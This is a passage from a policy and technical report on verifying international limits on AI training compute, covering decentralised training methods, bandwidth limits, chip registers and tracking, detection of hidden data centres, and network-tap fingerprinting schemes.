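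| Nous Research, Consilience | 40 billion | The company's Psyche network | Over the internet | At most about 6 × 10^23 operations |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Contributors who could join and leave freely | Infrequent, heavily compressed updates | Broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size |
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo | Up to 9 billion | Eight independent groups of accelerators | About a hundredth of the usual bandwidth | Matched ordinary training |

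Epoch AI is the source for the first three runs. The developers' report, *Covenant-72B* (2026), covers the fourth, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) covers the fifth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, describes a larger test of Google's method, with a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

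The loss of efficiency seems to depend on the number of groups. From earlier DiLoCo experiments, Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the same trend continued to 10,000 groups, a developer would need about six times as many operations for the same result. Google's newer experiments found no clear loss with eight groups. For example, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cautions that most research had compared how well the models predict text, with little testing on practical tasks after fine-tuning. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* still treats the quality of the combined updates as the method's main weakness.

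The difference between eight groups and 10,000 matters to a verifier. A company with a handful of large data centres may be able to train across them with almost no loss in quality. A run over thousands of small sites would probably waste much of its computing, and if the rule caps operations, the wasted operations count towards the cap.

Runs over the internet are also still small. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade. They may reach legal thresholds much sooner. The Templar network, which hosted the Covenant run, sustained about 9 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, it would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over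 four months.

### What this does to the FLOP log

In the INTELLECT-1 training run, contributors worked separately for 38 minutes between exchanges. Adding ten seconds to each exchange would have lengthened the run by less than half a percent, so a delay of seconds no longer keeps clusters from training in parallel. Doubling the length of the run would have required a delay of about 45 minutes at each exchange. A delay that long is acceptable for training data but not for users waiting for an answer, so on machines that answer users the verifier has to limit the volume of incoming data instead.

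In Google's design, the groups of accelerators, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues call learners, normally do not communicate with each other. They send fragments of the model to a central "syncer", which runs entirely on CPUs, combines the fragments and returns the result. A verifier who had put interlocks only on accelerators would therefore have none where the learners' work is combined. The logs would stop at the syncer, and each learner would receive the combined weights as plain data.

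The verifier could close this gap by giving the syncer's machines guarantee processors that merge the logs, as Petrie and Aarne propose for switches that do arithmetic. Few machines should need them, since the syncer does little computing. Without these processors, the verifier would still detect a problem through the outside-data rules, because each learner in the experiments received a fragment at every training step, which would produce a continuous stream of unexplained entries.

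The cluster's membership can also change during the run. In one experiment, Google began with four learners and added up to 12 more for part of the time, to imitate spare capacity that becomes available at night. The prover would have to update its declaration each time learners joined or left. The verifier would also have to decide whether a cluster-size limit applies to the learners working at one moment or to all that ever took part. The FLOP log is less affected by these changes because it keeps the counts from learners that have left.

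A verifier can't treat training across several sites as suspicious in itself. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents it as a way for European countries to train frontier models even though no single site has enough power or chips. Google pursued it mainly for reliability. In its simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, training with eight learners used 88 percent of the available time for useful work, compared with 58 percent for the usual method.

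### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same work as answering a user. The machines that produce them can use a version of the model two to five updates old, so they can exchange data with the machines that adjust the weights without either side waiting.

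The largest decentralised training run that Epoch AI found was INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that produced attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was larger but was trained centrally, so it doesn't show that decentralised training works at that scale.

If that ratio is typical, about 80 percent of the computing in such a run takes place on loosely connected machines that appear to be serving users. A cautious monitor on those machines would classify the work as inference, which would be correct in a narrow sense. The FLOP log doesn't require this classification. If the machines have interlocks, their FLOP counts arrive with the attempts and are added to the model's total. Failed attempts are also counted, provided that the same machine later sends a successful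 one.

Without interlocks, the attempts arrive as text and count as zero. A run that used 100 units, 80 of them to produce attempts, would receive a certificate for 20. Checking the volume of data would help little, because text takes up so little space. An auditor would have a better chance, because text from a model could not pass as human work if the auditor managed to trace its source.

### Rules based on cluster size or link speed

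Some rules use fast links as a sign that machines are working together, as the revoked American order of 2023 did. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, drafted an agreement with stricter rules. It would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Machines would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between them exceeded 25 gigabits per second in total, or if somebody had networked them to do a job together.

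| Link or limit | Speed | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Networking test in the revoked American order | 100 Gbit/s | 12,500 |
| Networking test in MIRI's draft agreement | 25 Gbit/s | 3,125 |
| Links between four regions in the test of Google's method | 2–5 Gbit/s | 250–625 |
| Typical home upload | 60 Mbit/s | 7.5 |
| Limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested | 8 Mbit/s | 1 |

The links between the four regions were at least five times slower than the lower of the two legal speed thresholds, so a link-speed test cannot rule out that separate clusters are training one model. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), large cloud companies could train across their own sites and communities could train over the internet. Both possibilities weaken the assumption that a training run is large, visible and in one place. According to the study's abstract, such runs would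 also be harder to detect and shut down, although export controls on chips would still matter.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft left this gap. The last part of the definition already prohibited such training whatever the link speed, but inspectors who found one small cluster would have had little basis for proving it was part of a larger network. MIRI simulated training over many small sites, extrapolating from published experiments, and then added a memory limit. A cluster must now also register if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

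The memory limit allows fewer chips in each unregistered cluster. MIRI estimates that it would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Tens of thousands of sites would need technicians, any of whom might report the operation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, likewise recommends combining memory and compute thresholds with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection. These measures are meant to find the machines and the people who run them, because measuring link speed is no longer enough.

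### Limiting the links instead of measuring them

A verifier could also require slow links between small groups of accelerators, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 as "Fixed Set". Accelerators have fast connections within their group and are hard to connect to other groups at high speed. Each group can run a large model and answer users, but many groups cannot efficiently train one together. Encrypted cluster formation could enforce the same arrangement by giving the keys to a group's data only to its approved members.

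The idea depends on training producing far more traffic than answering users. For the same 671-billion-parameter model, the gradients amount to 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per number, and in ordinary training each copy of the model has to exchange them at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the traffic at roughly 100 gigabytes per second. A group that answers users only receives questions and returns text, which takes about one megabyte per second, about 100,000 times less.

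To test this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They fine-tuned a dense language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. They also generated text, images and short videos, and trained the Llama model using DiLoCo, with data exchanged only every 500 steps.

| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
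|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 GB per second on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | Mostly none, with peaks of 150–200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 KB per second on average |
| Loading a model at the start | Briefly above 1 MB per second |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated both forms of training from all three forms of inference. DiLoCo reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its peaks were still at least 150 times the limit. If enforced as a hard cap, the limit would have kept ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alarm for traffic above 2 gigabytes in an hour, because their monitor took readings only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts.

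The margin is narrower for inference. A machine that generated images at 700 kilobytes per second for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes and set off the alarm. The 72-accelerator group in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate needs 1.4 megabytes per second, which is over the limit. The verifier would have to adjust the limit to each operator's business, and they expect the verifier and operator to negotiate when the default is too low.

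For training, the experiment tested only the basic form of DiLoCo. Training the 671-billion-parameter model with an exchange every 500 steps would still need about 270 megabytes per second on average. Compressed updates would need less, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they do not know whether a dangerous run could work with much lower traffic. A verifier would therefore have to repeat the test as training methods improve.

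The prototype was also only software. It ran on machines that the prover would control, and it counted traffic only on the main network card and the PCIe connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivial to falsify. They report that another group, Amodo, has built a hardware version that uses data processing units to limit each server tray's bandwidth, but they give no measurements for it. In an NVL72, limits on a tray's network cards would not affect NVLink, so the smallest group that the verifier could isolate this way would be a whole rack.

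The size of the group is a compromise. Operators often divide a large model among dozens or even hundreds of accelerators to answer users, so too small a group would obstruct legitimate work. But the limit does not restrict training inside the group, and 200 accelerators running at 10^15 operations per second each could do about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, almost a sixth of the European threshold. The limit also applies regardless of which model a group is running, so it can't support a rule about approved models.

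Reinforcement learning may weaken the separation further, since most of its computing is inference. Methods that train only a small set of added weights, such as LoRA, may also weaken it because they need to exchange far less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither approach and warn that limits might not work against them.

For reinforcement learning, the transfer of new weights may give the verifier a better signal than ordinary traffic, because the machines that produce attempts repeatedly need an updated model. INTELLECT-2's 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending them under a limit of 1 megabyte per second would take almost 18 hours. That limit alone would severely slow such a run, but operators who serve users also have to load models and will want an exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts,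 which would check them before passing them on. The server could also count the loads, and a machine that received slightly different weights several times a day would probably be taking part in training.

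## Accelerators and data centres that carry no monitor

FLOP logs, interlocks and bandwidth limits work only on machines that have them, so a certificate also depends on a fifth premise, that no contributing work ran anywhere else. Uninstrumented compute is any device that could do relevant work without a trusted monitor observing it. Practically every AI accelerator is now uninstrumented, because the guarantee processor is still a design.

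### Four effects on a certificate

A forbidden activity can run entirely on hardware that carries no monitor without making any of the developer's certificates false. A better monitor would not help the verifier in this case.

A developer can also feed results from unmonitored machines into monitored ones. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and the developer has a valid log for 9.5 × 10^25. Another 5 × 10^24 operations, done earlier on unmonitored machines, would bring the true total to the cap. That takes only a twentieth of the hardware needed for the whole run. But the verifier has a better chance of noticing, because the log would record the results as outside data.

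Once some chips carry monitors, chips without them become more attractive to anyone who wants to avoid a rule, and perhaps to honest developers too. Link encryption made one training test on Blackwell 13 percent slower per step, so an honest developer might still prefer a chip without it. Export controls offer a partial precedent. Aarne and Petrie say that after the United States tightened its definition of restricted chips in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. A rule that applied only to monitored chips could likewise push work towards unmonitored ones, and the monitors might then observe a falling share of the computing that AI rules depend on.

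Chips without a monitor also limit what a certificate can prove. Petrie and colleagues expect FlexHEG to show that no model above a threshold "has ever been trained on a particular set of flexHEG devices". A rival state wants to know that no such model was trained at all. To establish that, the verifier also needs a complete list of the prover's other chips and an account of what they did.

### How many unmonitored chips exist

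*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI data to put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

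It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI has identified sites that house about 15 percent of the total, or 3 million chips, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but says the exact volume is unknown. One prosecution gives some sense of scale. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that the US Justice Department charged three people in March with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. That would buy about 83,000 H100s at $30,000 each, but the real number of accelerators was probably lower because servers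 contain other expensive parts.

SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, now somewhat old, reported that manufacturers had also legally shipped over a million accelerators designed for China and kept just within American export limits. These chips may overlap with the 1.12 million in Epoch AI's data, so the two figures can't be added.

An agreement would also have to deal with chipmakers that never joined it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from producing accelerators without monitors. For now the supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that a secret factory could not produce frontier chips today and probably couldn't for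 some years. But if a factory operated openly in a country outside the agreement, detecting it would not stop it from making accelerators without monitors.

Consumer graphics cards are the hardest category to classify. Aarne and Petrie say Nvidia's best gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips, and arguably offer better value. They would still exempt gaming GPUs because they think there are too few for one actor to gather a frontier-scale stockpile, and that the attempt would become more obvious as that actor's share of sales grew. They also suggest asking distributors to document a random sample of sales, and perhaps placing a small tax on fast networking features in consumer chips. Small groups could still use these cards to fine-tune or run models. A monitor on new cards would do little to prevent this, because recalling the cards already sold would be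 impractical.

### How long monitors would take to displace older chips

For built-in monitors, Petrie and Aarne estimate a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, made up of one to four years of design work and 2.7 to 3.9 years of displacement. They call the design figure a rough estimate and note that Nvidia does not publish its schedules. The displacement figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis of how quickly new Nvidia chips overtake old ones in total computing power, counted from the launch of the new generation.

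The estimate counts from when the manufacturer begins active work. It also assumes that installed computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, because the old chips become marginal only relative to the new ones. For example, suppose all the growth comes from monitored chips. If the total doubles every year, the old stock falls to a tenth of it in 3.3 years. If the total grows by 50 percent a year, that takes 5.7 years. Petrie and Aarne make the same point without numbers.

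Ansari cites a separate estimate of 5.5 to 8 years, with 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment. He worries that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over roughly the same period, which would make any such requirement harder to impose.

Old chips will still exist after newer ones replace them at the frontier. If today's 20.2 million chips could each do 10^15 operations per second at full speed, and training used 40 percent of that, they could complete more than 600 runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days. By 2034 they might be a small share of the world's computing and still be enough to exceed a cap fixed in 2026. Retrofitting them would help, and Aarne and Petrie hope owners would return some existing chips for it.

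### The number of accelerators a forbidden run needs

At the same assumed speed and utilisation, one accelerator does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days:

10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21

A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,000 accelerators, 2.5 times as many as it would need if they ran at full speed throughout, which training rarely achieves. Those 32,000 are only 0.16 percent of the 20.2 million chips in existence, and about 3 percent of the million or so that might remain unaccounted for.

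The answer depends on the limit chosen. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals for international agreements, four of which would outright ban training above a stated amount of compute. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24 operations, and the two loosest set it at 10^27. Reaching those limits in 90 days would take about 320 and 320,000 accelerators, respectively.

The number of accelerators needed also depends on how long a run lasts. A verifier who assumes that every run lasts 90 days would look for clusters of 32,000 accelerators, but fewer than 8,000 could do the same work in a year.

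Better algorithms have a larger effect. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. The table starts with a capability that now takes 10^26 operations, and the number needed is assumed to fall each year to a third of the previous year's level. Each accelerator is assumed to draw about a kilowatt, including its share of the site's power use, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume for the H100.

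| Years from now | Operations needed | Accelerators for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 11 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 3.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 0.4 MW |

The rate is an assumption, and progress might be slower or uneven. If the requirement halved each year, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would be enough after about 20 months instead of 13. Faster chips would further reduce the number of accelerators needed. Cluster size matters because the methods for finding hidden sites work much better above 10,000 accelerators than below.

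### Sales records and chip registers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and several small ones can train a model together. Chips come from a few factories, so a verifier can track them from the time they are made.

For chips already sold, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records and any government registers. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of these chips in a limited number of large data centres and already keep export records. Epoch AI's work partly supports this, because outsiders using public information could name the owner of 78 percent of the chips. The census could still miss some chips, because governments may be able to make companies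 falsify their records, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could conclusively prove that a state has no secret data centre.

A register becomes much more useful when inspectors check random entries. Suppose it lists 20 million accelerators and 32,000 are no longer at their listed locations. A random sample of 1,000 would have about an 80 percent chance of including at least one missing accelerator, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 99 percent chance. If only 3,200 were missing, the chances would be 15 and 38 percent. In practice, inspectors would visit sites instead of individual chips, so they would need a larger sample if all the missing chips came from one place. Sampling the register also cannot reveal chips that were never on it.

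Aarne and Petrie would therefore extend the register to chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, with random visits to check that production lines make no unregistered chips. If this worked, the hidden stock could not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for hidden sites would then be needed only once per country, when it joined the agreement.

Customs and financial records may also help find accelerators that carry no monitor. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for regions that import more accelerators than their declared sites need, and having banks flag unusual purchases. Similar methods have been used to monitor arms exports and detect money laundering, but their success rate for AI chips doesn't seem to have been measured.

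### Location checks

A ping-based check estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with its private key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The result depends on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from elsewhere.

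CSET compared this approach with other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail. It judged a centralised ping system, with physical visits to follow up leads, the most robust and feasible option. It expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but non-trivial cost. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A chip that does not respond may be broken, switched off or smuggled, so someone has to check in person.

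Opinion is divided on whether location checks are reliable. Dorsey's commentary for the Heritage Foundation, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), supports delay-based checks and notes a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are unreliable and ineffective at scale, and might weaken the chips' security. A demonstration on cooperating machines does not show whether the checks would work on large numbers of chips whose owners may want to mislead the server.

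Even a perfect location check can't enforce a compute cap on its own. It can confirm that a registered chip is still in its declared data centre, where a monitor or an inspector might account for its work, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent accelerators in foreign data centres instead of buying them, and those chips would pass a location check. The US Commerce Department said in November 2026 that it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where this happens.

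### American legislation and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. A House committee voted 42–0 for it in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval the bill needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence package. The bill had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed that package every year for half a century.

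*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes the committee's version of the bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Acceptable mechanisms would include pings and periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that the text does not require random or short-notice audits, so an owner might have time to prepare. As quoted, the requirement also seems not to cover chips inside the United States or chips already abroad that stay with their owners.

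The bill would not create an on-chip enforcement mechanism. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, cites a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the tracking requirements as potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him that of course the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

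Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed the penalties for refusing. 100,000 GPUs is equal to about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's data, although the number covered should rise as the requirement takes effect.

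### Satellite images and electricity records

If a chip is missing from every register, the verifier has to find the building that houses it. The main sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign disappears as the site gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
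| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Some 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

The main test of satellite detection, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, used a classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single open study with very few small sites. Intelligence agencies may do better. However, nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,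 although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

A search of electricity records would turn up too many innocent sites. A utility would notice a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which draws a steady 10 megawatts. But by one estimate there are 335 to 1,325 known data centres above that size, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

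Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. Even a low rate would be a problem in detecting small sites, because a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million customers would give inspectors 10,000 buildings to visit. The method is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search, and it needs the utility's cooperation or an intelligence agency's access to the records.

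A hidden cluster of 32,000 accelerators in one building would therefore be a reasonable target for both methods. A cluster of 3,600, the size shown after two years in the table of algorithmic progress, probably would not be, and neither would a run divided between six or seven sites of 5,000 accelerators each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a 5,000-accelerator site to argue that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

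### Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Physical inspection is available now and requires no new hardware. Inspectors can count chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to show that none leave, but they need the host's permission and a known site. Random inspections of declared data centres can find undeclared clusters inside them, but someone has to discover an undeclared building before it can be inspected.

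People who worked on a hidden data centre are one possible source of evidence about it. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification that can each address hidden data centres. They use satellite images only as a supplement. They consider whistleblower programmes simple and nearly ready to use, but cannot say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

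If each informed member of staff has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a project, the chance of at least one report is roughly 87 percent with 200 such staff and 18 percent with 20. Independence is a generous assumption, because an organisation with something to hide would choose its staff carefully, and in some states reporting could be very dangerous.

Financial rewards may encourage more people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. Wasil and colleagues mention a case in which three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* describes a bill of that name that would pay and protect people who report violations of export controls. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, and it then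 went to the House. Because it concerns smuggling, it would help find diverted chips but would not reward someone for reporting an excessive training run on legally owned ones.

Intelligence agencies have found undeclared nuclear sites, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to look for secret data centres regardless of what an agreement says. They might notice AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, or industrial buildings with no clear purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find such evidence hard to check, which makes it less useful for verification.

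### Is it enough to cover the frontier?

Petrie and colleagues expect FlexHEG to govern only the most compute-intensive work, because determined actors will always have access to some computing outside the system.

One argument for accepting some unmonitored hardware is that frontier developers use very large clusters, which are expensive, employ many people and are hard to hide. If monitors covered those clusters and a census covered most of the rest, Aarne and Petrie think the remaining computing could be as marginal as consumer GPUs. They doubt that anyone will ever train a model that is powerful by the standards of its day on a large number of home computers.

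They also argue that the algorithmic advances that let a small cluster match last year's best model usually help a large cluster build a better one, so those with the most computing should stay ahead. Their stronger models can help defend against whatever weaker models make possible, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before others exploit them. On this view, an agreement should follow the frontier as it moves and need not keep a fixed level of ability out of reach for ever.

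Koopmanschap and Barten, however, conclude that if the computing needed for dangerous capabilities keeps falling, the threshold must fall too in order to prevent them. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should still work at a lower threshold, though at greater cost. The search for hidden sites would fail first, and monitoring under the agreement would then cover only the computing that members chose to show.

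These positions suit different rules, so they conflict less than they seem to. A rule meant to preserve a balance of power is about relative strength, and a rival with a few thousand old chips does not threaten that balance much. The defence is weaker for a danger that does not depend on who is ahead. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere would help only if it led to a vaccine or some other protection in time. Aarne and Petrie admit that even small amounts of computing could prove a serious threat, in which case they would rely on intelligence and police work, assisted by AI.

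The argument also seems to depend on frontier models continuing to improve. If an agreement halted larger training runs, monitored developers could no longer build much stronger models to stay ahead of hidden developers. Controlling factories would keep a hidden stock of a million accelerators from growing, but with the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, that stock could do in 90 days what would have taken it nine months the year before. A halt would therefore need a better initial census of accelerators than a rule that lets the frontier advance. It might also need limits on algorithmic research, which no on-chip monitor could check.

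Aarne and Petrie propose that members renegotiate the limits as they learn more, for example by reducing the size of the clusters that may operate without monitors. That seems sensible, but it requires the verifier to notice that a limit is too loose before somebody exploits it. A low threshold for registration would help. Registering a chip is a small burden, and extending oversight later is much easier if the verifier already knows who has the chip.

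## Monitors outside the chip: network taps and power meters

Almost no accelerator in use today has a guarantee processor, and new chips that included one would take years to replace the old ones. In an alternative approach, the verifier does not rely on the accelerators being trustworthy, and instead monitors what crosses a boundary around a rack, a group of racks or a whole data centre. Network taps record the data by copying or fingerprinting the traffic on a cable, and meters on the power supply record the electricity.

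### The case for leaving the chips untrusted

One reason for this approach is that an agreement between governments might need verification within weeks or months. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya therefore looks for devices that fit existing data centres and use parts already on sale. The whole system should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

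The other reason is that rival states would struggle to trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can alter a chip's behaviour by changing how its transistors are chemically treated, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to see under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust but, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. If that is right, an open design for the guarantee processor would not be enough, because the verifier would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched it.

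In Cankaya's system, each side relies only on its own processors and checks the other side's outputs. The parts that both sides have to inspect are much simpler. An optical splitter, for example, contains no logic to corrupt. It can be two glass fibres fused so that some of the light in one passes into the other.

Cankaya also wants the verification system to collect evidence that identifies each separate piece of AI work, because a total for training FLOP gives little information about which models ran or what they did. This evidence would support a wider range of rules than a FLOP certificate, but it would require far more checking.

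### Where outside monitors fit among six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chip | The accelerator's signed records of its own work | Flaws in the chip, and suppliers the verifier distrusts |
| 2. Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
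| 3. Analogue sensors | Power and other physical readings, plus partial re-running of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| 5. Interviews | Staff who reveal a violation unintentionally | Some people lie well |
| 6. National intelligence | Evidence that states collect for themselves | Other states find it hard to check |

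FlexHEG belongs to the second layer in this scheme because an interlock reads the traffic around an accelerator. The approaches therefore differ partly in how close the monitor is to the arithmetic. A NIC with an interlock is a kind of network tap that also controls encryption, adds up FLOP logs and can block transfers.

Separating the monitor from the accelerator lets engineers design it for security without slowing the chip, and lets the verifier replace a faulty monitor without replacing the accelerator. But the verifier then has to infer the chip's work from outside measurements. Baker and colleagues expect significant margins of error, so they think outside monitors suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Rules could tolerate less of it as dangerous capabilities came to need less computing.

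The six layers are also mostly plans. Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 expert interviews, and they expect that provers could circumvent both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. To work on their own, the second and third layers would also need a way to track chips from the factory, since a tap can't find an undeclared data centre.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

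A hidden training run is of little use to a prover who can't get the model out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, build on this idea. They would put a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between a data centre's accelerators and the outside world, and assume that the site has no other way out. The process would work as follows:

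1. Traffic reaches the gateway after the site has removed the encryption used on the internet, so the gateway normally handles readable data.
2. The gateway overwrites any parts of the packet headers that a sender could fill freely, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. This removes two places where a sender could hide a message.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
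4. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own records and confirms that nothing else left.
5. The prover stores the original data.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. The data go into a confidential facility, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the work and tests whether the rules allow it.
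7. The verifier receives the verdict without seeing the data.

The hashes commit the prover to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. If the verifier received a hash in April, the prover can't produce different data with the same hash in June.

The gateway needs random numbers to overwrite the headers, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither side can control the result.

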